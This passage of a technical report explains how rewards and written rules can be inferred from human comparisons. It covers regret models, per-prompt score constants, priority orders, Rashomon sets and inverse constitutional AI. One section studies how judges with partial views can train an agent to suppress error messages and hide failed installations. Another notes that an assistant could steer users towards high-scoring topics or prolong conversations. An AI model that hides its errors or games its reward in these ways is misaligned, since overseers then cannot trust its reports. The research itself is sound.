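Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose the judge instead clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, no matter how much better one outcome is than the other. Her frequencies then show only the order of the outcomes. An analyst who still fits the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair will place the safe outcome halfway between winning and losing, and will conclude that gambling and playing safe are equally good, whether the prize is 9, 11 or 1,000.

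### When summed rewards are not enough

Knox and colleagues use a more lenient standard than Skalse and colleagues. They count a reward function as identified if every candidate that fits unlimited comparisons leads to the same best policies. They assume that all the segments a judge compares have the same length, as is common in practice, and find three cases in which summed rewards fail even this standard.

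One is the absence of mistakes, as in the gamble. The problem can also arise when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a reward of −2 or finish in two steps. Finishing is better than quitting if each step has a reward of −0.9, for a total of −1.8, but worse if each step has a reward of −1.1, for a total of −2.2. A judge who compares single steps without error prefers the step to quitting in both cases, so her answers are the same.

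Comparisons of one-step segments can also fail to identify the best choice when the discount factor is unknown. Suppose that moving to B gives Grace a reward of −5, each later year there gives 1, and each year without moving gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving is worth −5 + 9 = 4, and with 0.8 it is worth −5 + 4 = −1. One-year clips have the same rewards whichever discount factor applies, so we cannot tell from comparing them whether she should move.

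In the remaining case, the agent's actions affect when the task ends. Suppose a delivery van gets −1 for each move until it reaches its destination, with no discounting. The best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for each move makes every move worth +1. A two-move route is then worth 2 and a six-move detour is worth 6, so the best policy is to avoid the destination and keep collecting rewards forever.

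Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot reveal this change. If one three-step segment has a return of −3 and another has a return of −4 because part of its road is rougher, the judge prefers the first 73% of the time. Adding 2 to each step's reward raises both returns by 6, to 3 and 2. The difference is still 1, so the judge still prefers the first segment 73% of the time.

This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, which allows fragments of different lengths. Before the change, a one-step fragment has a total reward of −1 and a two-step fragment has −2, so the judge prefers the shorter one 73% of the time. Afterwards the totals are 1 and 2, and she prefers the longer one 73% of the time. Fragments of equal length can also reveal the constant if the van arrives early in some of them and the learner knows that waiting at the destination has reward 0. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens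 in general when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

Comparing clips of different lengths can identify a constant added to every step's reward only if the judge adds up the rewards. If she judges clips by their average reward per step, adding 2 to every step raises both averages by 2, so her choices don't change and the constant can't be identified from them.

Researchers often avoid the problem by making every run of a task equally long, so that a constant cannot change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues suspect this practice may be partly a response to the weakness of the summed-reward model. In their experiments on tasks that could end early, the model performed catastrophically unless they added a stopgap fix.

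### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the *regret* of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total reward the agent would get from a state by acting optimally. The probability of preferring the first segment is then a logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's. If outcomes are uncertain, the formula compares each action's average result with that of the best action, so a foolish gamble still counts as a mistake when it pays off.

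Suppose the van is five moves from its destination, so V is −5. Two moves in the right direction have a total reward of −2 and leave it three moves away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves in the wrong direction also have a total reward of −2 but leave it seven moves away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A judge who only sums rewards finds the two segments equally good, while one who uses regret prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

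Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the best policies, for segments of any length and even if the judge makes no mistakes or the discount factor is unknown. This is because segments with zero regret rank highest, and together they contain all the optimal actions and no others.

The judge in this proof already knows the best behaviour, so her comparisons resemble an expert's demonstrations. Shaping changes neither regret nor expert demonstrations, so a reward learned from either the comparisons or the demonstrations can mislead in a new environment. Noisy comparisons of summed rewards identify more about the reward function, if people really make such comparisons.

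To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed this by $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

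They scored each model on held-out answers by the average negative log probability it gave to the participants' choices.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicted participants' answers better, even though the researchers had designed the map so that participants would struggle to find the best route from most positions. Regret still left most of the uncertainty in the answers unexplained. Among segment pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, participants tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, so the sum alone cannot account for their choices.

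The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and tested the resulting policies. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

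### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study judges who see only partial evidence of what an agent did, such as the log of a software installation. The judge averages the returns of everything that may have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. Unlimited noisy comparisons reveal these averages up to a constant, but not always the individual returns.

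In one of their examples, an agent installs a program and can choose to suppress error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. Suppose a judge called Iris then thinks the agent is equally likely to have suppressed errors or not. All three rewards below fit her comparisons.

| Success, errors not suppressed | Success, errors suppressed | Average for Iris |
|---|---|---|
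| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| −90 | 110 | 10 |

Suppose the rewards in the first row are correct and the installation succeeds half the time. A visible failure has a reward of −5 and a hidden one has a reward of −6. Leaving the messages on then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and suppressing them has an expected reward of 2. Under the rewards in the second row, the expected reward is −2.5 for leaving the messages on and 7 for suppressing them. An agent trained on the second row's rewards would hide its errors, even though the learner knew exactly what Iris believed and fitted all her answers perfectly.

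Lang and colleagues prove that the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that some reward function can produce and that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever she sees. Sometimes no such change exists, as in their second example, where an agent installs Python and may then install another program, NumPy. The judge cannot tell whether the agent installed NumPy silently or did not try. But other runs, which she can tell apart, determine the return for installing Python and stopping. That return and her average over the two cases she cannot distinguish determine the return for installing NumPy silently.

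A learner that ignores partial observation assumes that whatever looks good to the judge is good. It never found the best policy in four simulated cases. A learner that used the judge's true beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In practice, developers would have to estimate those beliefs. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

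### One constant for each prompt

Developers of language models usually treat a response as a trajectory with a single step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a *reward model* scores two responses to the same prompt, and how training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts.

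The two reward models below therefore predict the same choices.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good poem | 2 | 2 |
| Weak poem | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer about tax | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong answer about tax | 0 | 10 |

Both models lead to the same choice of poem and tax answer. The constant also does no harm if developers train a language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Every possible response to the tax question gains the same 10 points, so the best probability to give each response stays the same.

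The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who uses Model 2 and keeps only responses that score above 5 will keep the wrong answer about tax and discard the good poem. A developer who uses average scores to find which topics need more work could make a similar mistake.

They can also matter in conversations, where one response influences the next prompt. An assistant trained to maximise its total score under Model 2 would gain about 10 points by steering the user towards tax. Adding the same constant to every response's score can also do harm because it may reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation, as in the example of the van that never arrives.

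In practice, a reward model is a single network that scores responses to every prompt, so it produces a definite score difference between a poem and a tax answer. But *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that scores are comparable only between responses or features connected by similar training comparisons. Without such a connection, the differences depend on how the network generalises. An analyst could remove the constants by assuming that the reward depends only on, say, accuracy and length, with the same weights for every prompt. Comparisons within prompts might then identify those weights, but the ranking across prompts would depend on that assumption.

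Asking judges how strongly they prefer one response does not help, because the strength of a preference is also a difference between two scores. Developers could instead ask which of two responses to different prompts answers its own prompt better. If judges can make these comparisons on a common scale, a chain of them would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset.

### Habits that look like values

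Even the differences within a prompt may not measure what developers want. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies judges who do not fully attend to a comparison and partly follow a default, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. It first shows that a set of scores can reproduce these judges' choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds of their choices sum to zero around every cycle. For example, if the log-odds are 1 for *a* over *b* and 1 for *b* over *c*, they must be −2 for *c* over *a*.

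Choices can pass this test and still misrepresent what a judge would prefer on reflection. Suppose that on reflection she would value a thorough answer at 2 and a brief one at 1, but habit adds 1.5 to the brief one. The fitted scores then favour the brief answer by 0.5, and a model trained on them learns to give the worse answer. If the habit adds a fixed amount to each answer, the logarithms still sum to zero around every cycle, so the test cannot detect it. With only two responses to a prompt, there is no cycle to check.

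The comparisons identify the sum of the judge's considered preference and her habit, but not each part separately. More answers given in the same hurry would only measure that sum more precisely. Developers could try to separate the parts by giving some judges more time on the same pairs, if they are willing to assume the slower answers are closer to what the judges really value.

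## Explicit rules: how many weightings, priority orders and rule lists fit

The proofs about rewards and returns mostly assumed unlimited data. An analyst with only a few hundred comparisons can ask which rules her data already exclude. If the rule must belong to a known, finite family, she can list every rule in it, remove those that contradict the choices, and count the rest. She can then check which comparisons the remaining rules would decide differently.

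### How fast the number of rules grows

Ann could have 12 weighted rules with three yes-or-no criteria. To count the rules for more criteria, we can treat each choice as a comparison between the total weight of the criteria that favour the first answer and the total weight of those that favour the second. Each set of weights ranks all possible groups of criteria by total weight. If no two groups tie, two sets of weights lead to the same choices exactly when they produce the same ranking.

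Probability theorists count the same rankings. If the weights add up to 1, we can read them as probabilities, and the ranking orders events from least to most likely. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that any positive utilities also define such an order. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements* gives 2, 14 and 516 rankings for three, four and five elements, with the order of the single elements fixed. For three elements, the two rankings differ only in whether the heaviest element outweighs the other two combined. Multiplying these counts by the 6, 24 or 120 orders of the criteria gives the number of weighted rules.

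| Criteria | Weighted rules | Priority orders | Weighted rules, directions unknown | Priority orders, directions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 96 | 48 |
| 4 | 336 | 24 | 5,376 | 384 |
| 5 | 61,920 | 120 | 1,981,440 | 3,840 |
| 6 | 89,414,640 | 720 | 5,722,536,960 | 46,080 |

The last two columns apply if the observer does not know which way each criterion points, for example whether Ann prefers short or long answers. Each criterion then doubles the count.

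Every priority order leads to the same choices as some weighted rule, but the share of weighted rules that match a priority order shrinks as criteria are added. With three criteria, half of the weighted rules have an equivalent priority order. The share falls to one in 14 with four criteria and one in 516 with five. A priority order that reproduces a varied record of choices is therefore less likely to do so by coincidence with five criteria than with three. The chooser may still be weighing the criteria, though, and real weights need not be spread evenly over the 61,920 weighted rules for five criteria.

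The number of questions needed can grow much more slowly than the number of possible rules. In the worst case, each answer eliminates at most half of the remaining rules, so 12 rules require at least four questions, 336 require nine and 61,920 require sixteen. Seven criteria allow about a trillion rules, and forty questions might be enough. *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations* (1976) gives bounds on the number of rules that grow exponentially with the square of the number of criteria, so the minimum number of questions grows roughly with that square.

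A lucky choice of questions can identify a rule with fewer answers. Christian, Conder and Slinko prove in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings* that at least *n* − 1 answers are necessary to determine a weighted rule over *n* criteria. Sometimes *n* − 1 are enough. Ann's last two answers would have identified her rule without the five before them, but an observer would have had to know which two questions to ask.

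With five or more criteria, some answers contain no cycle and still fit no weights, as *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) recounts from work by Kraft and colleagues in 1959. Suppose someone's choices imply all four of these inequalities between her weights:

- *w*₁ < *w*₂ + *w*₃
- *w*₃ + *w*₄ < *w*₁ + *w*₂
- *w*₂ + *w*₅ < *w*₁ + *w*₃
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ < *w*₄ + *w*₅

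Each weight appears equally often on the left and on the right, so adding the four lines would give a total smaller than itself, and no weights can satisfy them all. Yet a person could give these answers and still rank all groups of criteria in a consistent order, in which adding the same criterion to two groups never changes which is ahead. With four or fewer criteria, every such order has weights that produce it.

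### Learning a priority order from comparisons

Suppose Jack judges answers on accuracy, brevity and politeness, and we know that he likes more of each. He makes 18 choices. In five, he chooses a more accurate answer over a briefer one that is equally polite (+,−,0). In nine, he chooses a briefer answer over a more polite one that is equally accurate (0,+,−). In the other four, he chooses a more polite answer over a more accurate one that is equally brief (−,0,+). We want to find the priority order that reproduces the most of these choices.

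A quick method is to start with the criterion that gets the most choices right, remove the comparisons it decides, and repeat. Brevity gets nine right, so it comes first. That leaves the four comparisons in which brevity is equal, and politeness gets all of them right, for a total of 13. But putting accuracy first, then brevity, then politeness reproduces 14. The quick method doesn't find this order because it puts brevity first, which gets wrong the five choices in which Jack preferred accuracy to brevity.

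We could try all six orders here, but ten criteria have 3,628,800 orders. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, avoid checking every order by building up from small sets of criteria. The last criterion in a list decides only the comparisons in which all the others are equal, whatever order those others are in. So with a given criterion last, the best score for the set is the best score for the others plus whatever the last one adds. We try each criterion in last place and keep the highest total.

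| Criteria used | Best order | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 5 |
| Brevity | Brevity | 9 |
| Politeness | Politeness | 4 |
| Accuracy and brevity | Accuracy, brevity | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Accuracy and politeness | Politeness, accuracy | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Brevity and politeness | Brevity, politeness | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| All three | Accuracy, brevity, politeness | 14 + 0 = 14 |

Ten criteria have only 1,024 subsets, so the table stays manageable. If a criterion has several values, such as the colour of a car, the same method also finds the best order of its values. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and there may be no method that is always fast, because finding the best list is NP-hard.

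The best list may fit only slightly better than others. The order brevity, politeness, accuracy reproduces 13 of Jack's choices, one fewer than the best list, even though it puts accuracy last instead of first and disagrees with the best list on nine of the 18 comparisons.

Moussa and Liu tested three methods on artificial data. They drew a random list over ten attributes with five values each. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ complete lists of this kind. They used the list to answer between 1,000 and 1,000,000 random comparisons, then reversed 15% of the answers. Each method learned from 80% of the comparisons and predicted the rest.

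The exact method predicted best. A genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random lists and repeatedly keeps and varies the best 50, came within 1% of it but took longer. The quick method, which Moussa and Liu call greedy, was the least accurate. Because 15% of the test answers were also reversed, even the true list would have predicted only about 85% of them correctly. Every answer was generated from a priority order before some were reversed, so the experiment tests how well the methods search for a list, but not whether people use one.

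If Jack never made a mistake, the task would be much easier. George, Wilson and O'Sullivan (2024) describe a fast test of whether any priority order fits every answer in *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models*. We find a criterion that opposes none of the choices, put it first, set aside the comparisons it decides, and repeat with the rest. If no such criterion remains before every choice is explained, no priority order fits. Jack's choices fail at the first step because each criterion opposes some of them. Without the four choices of (−,0,+), putting accuracy first and brevity second would fit all the others.

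The test no longer works if criteria can share a level, for instance if someone adds up the sugar and fat in a dessert and looks at calories only to break ties. Deciding whether any such rule fits is then NP-complete. In a plain priority order, adding a criterion that contradicts none of the remaining choices never prevents a fit later, but with shared levels it can, because a criterion used alone can no longer be paired with another.

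### Trees, and what people bought

A priority order applies the same criteria in the same order to everything. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) studies trees, in which the next criterion can depend on the value of an earlier one. In its example, a traveller would always rather leave now than next month. If she leaves next month, she cares next about avoiding planes and last about the city. If she leaves now, she judges city and transport together. She then prefers driving to city 2 over flying to city 1, and flying to city 1 over driving to city 3.

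This freedom adds many rules. With one yes-or-no attribute at each branching point, we can choose the first attribute in *n* ways and its better value in two, and then build a separate tree for each value. So if T(*n*) is the number of trees,

T(*n*) = 2*n* × T(*n* − 1)², with T(1) = 2.

Three attributes allow 1,536 trees and four allow 18,874,368, compared with 48 and 384 priority orders. A record of choices that fits only one priority order may still fit thousands of trees.

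Fargier and colleagues learn from sales instead of comparisons, because a shop often knows what customers bought but not what they rejected. They assume that people buy an item more often the higher they rank it, and look for the order that gives the sold items the best average rank. They prove that finding this order takes polynomial time for ordinary priority orders.

An example with three yes-or-no attributes shows why. Suppose 90% of buyers choose a car with five doors, 70% choose an automatic gearbox and 60% choose red. Having the less popular value drops a car four places in the ranking on the first attribute, two on the second and one on the third. With doors first and colour last, the average rank of the chosen car is 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4. The reverse order gives 3.3. With yes-or-no attributes, the best order always starts with the one on which buyers agree most.

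The method therefore treats agreement among buyers as a measure of importance. Almost everyone might choose five doors because the dealer stocks little else, even if they care far more about the gearbox. Fargier and colleagues mention similar problems, including advertising and favourite items that are out of stock. A choice between a five-door manual and a three-door automatic would be better evidence, because a buyer who wants five doors and an automatic would have to give up one of them.

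### Keeping every rule that fits

An analyst can keep every rule that fits a person's choices and report the conclusions those rules share. In 2008 Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed this idea into *robust ordinal regression*. They consider every utility function that adds up a separate score for each criterion, never decreases when an option improves, and fits the person's answers. An option *x* is *necessarily* preferred to *y* if every such function gives *x* at least as much utility as *y*, and *possibly* preferred if at least one does. To test whether a preference is necessary, a computer finds the smallest value of U(*x*) − U(*y*) over all such functions U. The preference is necessary if that value is zero or more.

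Suppose Kate scores answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy and brevity, in that order, and chooses (8, 2) over (5, 6). If she uses a weight *w* for accuracy and 1 − *w* for brevity, her choice means that 3*w* > 4(1 − *w*), so *w* is above 4/7. She would then choose (7, 3) over (4, 6), which requires only that *w* be above 1/2. But she would choose (6, 1) over (4, 5) only if *w* is above 2/3, and her first choice doesn't determine whether it is.

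The conclusions depend on which family of rules we allow.

| New comparison | Priority orders | Fixed weights | Any non-decreasing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) or (5, 5) | First | First | First |
| (7, 3) or (4, 6) | First | First | Open |
| (6, 1) or (4, 5) | First | Open | Open |

A priority order that fits Kate's choice must put accuracy first, which settles all three comparisons. Under the most general family, she may care about accuracy only when it reaches 8, so her choice doesn't show that she would choose an answer that scores 7. The first row is still settled because, on both criteria, (9, 2) is at least as good as the answer she chose and (5, 5) is no better than the one she rejected.

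So a prediction is "necessary" only given the assumed family of rules. An analyst who assumes a priority order gets more predictions from the same answer, but some of them will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

We don't have to list every priority order that fits a person's answers to find out whether they all agree with a conclusion. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, add the opposite of the conclusion to the answers and test whether any order still fits. If none does, every order that fits the original answers agrees with the conclusion. For the types of statement they study, this test takes polynomial time, even when we don't know which value of each attribute the person prefers.

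In one of their examples, a traveller prefers a daytime economy flight with KLM to a night-time business flight with KLM. She also likes the night-time business flight with KLM at least as much as a daytime economy flight with LAN. Every priority order that fits these answers puts the airline first and ranks KLM above LAN. The answers do not determine whether time or class comes next. Either way, she would choose a daytime economy flight with LAN over a night-time business flight with LAN, because these two flights differ in the same way as the two KLM flights.

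### Choosing the next comparison

If the remaining rules all predict the same answer to a question, asking it cannot eliminate any of them. A good question divides the rules as evenly as possible by the answers they predict.

Eight rules were left after Ann's first five comparisons. Only four questions could distinguish between any of them.

| Next question | Rules left after each possible answer |
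|---|---|
| Brevity against politeness | 4 or 4 |
| Accuracy against brevity | 5 or 3 |
| Accuracy against politeness | 5 or 3 |
| Accuracy against both others | 2 or 6 |

Ann was asked the last of these questions, and her answer happened to leave two rules. The first question would have been safer, because either answer leaves four. A second question, comparing accuracy with whichever of the two she preferred, would then leave two rules, and a third would always identify hers. So three well-chosen questions are enough, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer, because two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four rules.

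This counts every rule equally. An analyst who thinks some rules are more likely than others should divide the total probability evenly instead of the number of rules.

Mistakes are a bigger problem. If Ann answers wrongly once, a method that eliminates every contradicted rule also eliminates the correct one, and later questions cannot bring it back. Repeating important questions helps, and so does lowering a contradicted rule's probability instead of eliminating it.

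With finely graded scores, the most informative questions may also be the ones people answer least reliably. Suppose Kate's true weight on accuracy is 0.8 and the analyst has narrowed it to between 0.78 and 0.82. Any question that could narrow this range further must offer her two answers she values almost equally. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she would then choose almost at random, so the analyst would need to repeat the question many times to narrow the range.

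### Choices that go in a circle

Leo chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a melon and a melon over an apple. Dan's purchases formed the same cycle. No utility function fits it, but Leo may still be following an orderly procedure.

In 2007 Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied people who use one criterion to draw up a shortlist and a second to choose from it. Suppose an apple costs €3, a pear €2 and a melon €1. Leo likes apples best and melons least. He first drops any fruit that costs at least €2 more than another on offer, then takes the one he likes best from what is left. He takes the apple over the pear and the pear over the melon, because the prices in each pair differ by only €1 and he can choose the fruit he prefers. He takes the melon over the apple because the apple costs €2 more.

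Other two-step rules also fit. The simplest have a first step in which one fruit eliminates one other.

| First step | Choice from all three fruits |
|---|---|
| The melon eliminates the apple | Pear |
| The apple eliminates the pear | Melon |
| The pear eliminates the melon | Apple |

In each case, the second step decides the other two pairs. All three rules produce the same pairwise choices, so asking Leo about more pairs of these fruits wouldn't distinguish them. Offering him all three fruits at once would show which rule fits.

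However, the first step may eliminate more than one fruit. If the melon eliminates the apple and the apple eliminates the pear, Leo is left with the melon, as in the second row. Each row has an alternative like this that leads to the same choice from every menu of these fruits. So we can infer from the three-way choice what Leo would take from any such menu, but not which fruits his first criterion eliminates. A price change might settle this. If the apple became cheaper and he then started to take it over the melon, price would be a good candidate for the first criterion.

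Two-step rules cannot explain every set of choices. For example, none would fit if Leo chose the apple over the pear and over the melon, but chose the pear from all three. Neither the pear nor the melon eliminates the apple in a pair, so the apple would survive the first step with all three on offer. It would then beat any other fruit that survived.

A looser explanation is that Leo has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler showed in 2002 that any choices from menus drawn from *n* options can be explained with at most *n* − 1 rankings. Pick an option *z* that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option, make a ranking with that option first and *z* second. When the person chooses an option other than *z*, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. When the person chooses *z*,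 the menu lacks some other option, and the ranking that starts with the missing option explains the choice.

Two rankings are always enough to explain a set of pairwise choices. Any ranking of the fruits and its exact reverse will do, because whichever fruit Leo chooses from a pair, one of the two ranks it higher. So pairwise data can never contradict the claim that someone switches between two rankings, unless the claim also specifies when she switches.

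### Counting rules that fit almost as well

Real records contain mistakes, so it is usually useful to count the rules whose fit is within a chosen margin of the best, which are called the Rashomon set. Researchers have listed this set completely for a few simple types of rule, but mostly for classification data, where each case has some features and a yes-or-no label, rather than for choices between two options.

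Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend within two years. A *rule list* is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. They allowed at most three rules, including a final "otherwise", and built the conditions from 64 candidate terms. The best list misclassified 34.8% of the 6,489 people in the training data. Predicting that nobody reoffends has an error rate 10 percentage points higher.

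There were 5,679 lists within 9 points of the best and 11,446 within 10, but many of these are barely better than a constant prediction, if at all, so a margin of one point is more informative. Replacing the best list with another within one point of it could change 11% of the predictions, and 29% of people would get a different prediction from at least one list in that set.

Two rule lists can have similar accuracy but use different information. One list in the study predicts reoffending for people with a juvenile felony who currently face a felony charge, and for people with more than three prior offences and no juvenile misdemeanours. Another predicts it for men with any juvenile crime and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. The first list is right 62.5% of the time and the second 60.9%, but their predictions differ for 32.5% of people.

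Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, counted rule sets built from 30 candidate rules. Their rule sets predict "yes" if any rule in the set applies, and the rules have no priority order. In this report, "rule set" usually has a broader meaning, a list of principles with a rule for combining them. They counted the sets whose penalty, equal to the error rate plus 0.1 for every rule, fell below a fixed ceiling.

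| Data | Cases | Ceiling | Rule sets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 0.5 | 15 |
| US voters, Republican or Democrat | 435 | 0.8 | 364 |
| Credit scoring | 690 | 0.8 | 2,807 |

The numbers are a poor guide to which task is more ambiguous, because the ceilings differ and some are high. A ceiling of 0.8 admits a single rule that is wrong 70% of the time. The study's more useful finding is that an analyst may not need the full list. In a COMPAS example with 2,003 rule sets, samples of 400 gave close estimates of how much the sets relied on each feature. In another with 1,409, a 10% sample gave a good picture of how the sets varied on four measures of fairness, except for some of the lowest values.

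Sampling rules from a complete list can give different results from repeatedly fitting a model to parts of the data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) compared a complete enumeration of small decision trees that fit the data well with several such shortcuts. Fitting the best tree to each of many subsamples often produced the same tree again, or trees that fitted the full data too badly to be included in the enumeration. An analyst who got the same tree from ten subsamples might wrongly conclude that no other tree fits about as well.

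How many rules fit also depends on the type of rule considered. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) used a quickly built decision tree as a benchmark and looked for rule lists whose combined error and complexity came within 10% of the tree's. On three datasets, about bicycles, customer churn and forest cover, there were none. An analyst who considered only lists would have found the best list and others nearly as good, without noticing that trees did better.

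The way the analyst codes the data can hide further rules. Enumeration methods usually convert a number such as age into a few yes-or-no questions. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the original numbers, and its experiments show that coarse coding can miss many trees and some important features. Recording which answer is more accurate but not by how much could have the same effect.

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) note in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* that even the newer methods for rules scale poorly as the margin, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) eases the problem for trees by producing them from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point knowing that none of the remaining trees is better than those she already has.

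We can apply these methods to choices by treating each comparison as a classification case. The features are statements such as "accuracy favours the first answer" and "accuracy favours the second answer", and the label is whether the person chose the first answer. Ben's priority order becomes a rule list: if accuracy favours the first answer, choose the first; otherwise, if accuracy favours the second, choose the second; and so on for brevity and politeness.

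Swapping the two answers should reverse the prediction, but an ordinary classification method does not enforce this, so it also counts lists that favour whichever answer comes first. An analyst can exclude those lists, or keep them if she suspects that people have this habit. Ben's order takes six rules and a final "otherwise" when translated into a rule list, so a limit of three rules would exclude it.

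The rule counts from the reoffending and mushroom data do not apply to pairwise comparisons. How many rules fit a set of comparisons depends on how noisy the answers are, how often the criteria conflict and which criteria the analyst includes, none of which can be inferred from those data.

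## Written principles extracted from language-model preference data

Jack judged answers on three known criteria, but developers who collect choices between language-model answers rarely know which criteria their annotators used. An annotator may have cared about anything from a factual error to an emoji. An analyst therefore has to find the criteria as well as how they combine. Nobody can list every principle that could be written in ordinary language, so the methods below generate a limited pool of candidates and test only those.

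### From choices to a constitution

In *constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers by a short list of written principles, and developers use its judgments for training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start with the judgments and look for the list that best reproduces them:

arg max over *c* of agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*M(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*.

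Here *c* is a constitution with |*c*| principles, *p*ₒ stands for the original choices, and *p*M(*c*) stands for the choices a language model M makes when given *c*. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match. The limit *n* is usually five.

M interprets the principles and resolves conflicts between them, so it also acts as the combining rule. Clifford and colleagues later found that a language-model judge and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of comparisons when both used the same principles.

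Findeis and colleagues search for a good constitution in five steps. Suppose Maya asks how to remove a wine stain and chooses a long answer with numbered steps over a short paragraph.

1. **Generate.** A language model sees both answers and Maya's choice, and suggests rules of at most ten words that might explain it. It does this with two different prompts, one of which asks for bad qualities, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds. It might suggest "Select the response that provides a numbered list", "…mentions baking soda" and "…is overly long".
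2. **Cluster.** An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar ones. The numbered-list principle joins "…presents steps as a list", which came from someone else's choice.
3. **Sample.** The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. **Test.** The language model applies each remaining principle to every training comparison. It says which answer the principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
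5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top *n*.

With 65 training comparisons, the last two steps might go like this.

| Principle | Applies to | Right | Wrong | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
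| Is overly long | 62 | 36 | 26 | +10 | Ranked first |
| Provides a numbered list | 8 | 6 | 2 | +4 | Ranked second |
| Mentions baking soda | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Dropped, applies too rarely |
| Feels casual and friendly | 40 | 17 | 23 | −6 | Dropped, usually wrong |

The numbered-list principle is right 75% of the time and the length principle only 58%, but length ranks higher because it applies to almost every pair.

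These steps only approximate the formula. The formula scores a whole constitution, whereas step 4 scores each principle separately, so the top five may all get the same comparisons right. The greedy method for learning priority orders, by contrast, chose its second criterion only after setting aside the comparisons that the first had decided. An optional extra round of clustering removes similar principles, but two principles with different meanings can still favour the same answers. If the language model never suggests a criterion in step 1, no later step can add it.

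### Results on real choices

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on several collections of human choices. They mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, OpenAI models current in 2024 and since replaced by much stronger ones. The percentages below are for GPT-4o, averaged over six runs.

| Choices | Tested on unseen pairs? | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
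|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 65 training and 65 test pairs | Yes | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval with labels flipped, 65 and 65 | Yes | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval with labels flipped, 324 and 324 | Yes | 34% | 61% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A, 12 pairs | No | 83% | 93% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B, 9 pairs | No | 89% | 94% |
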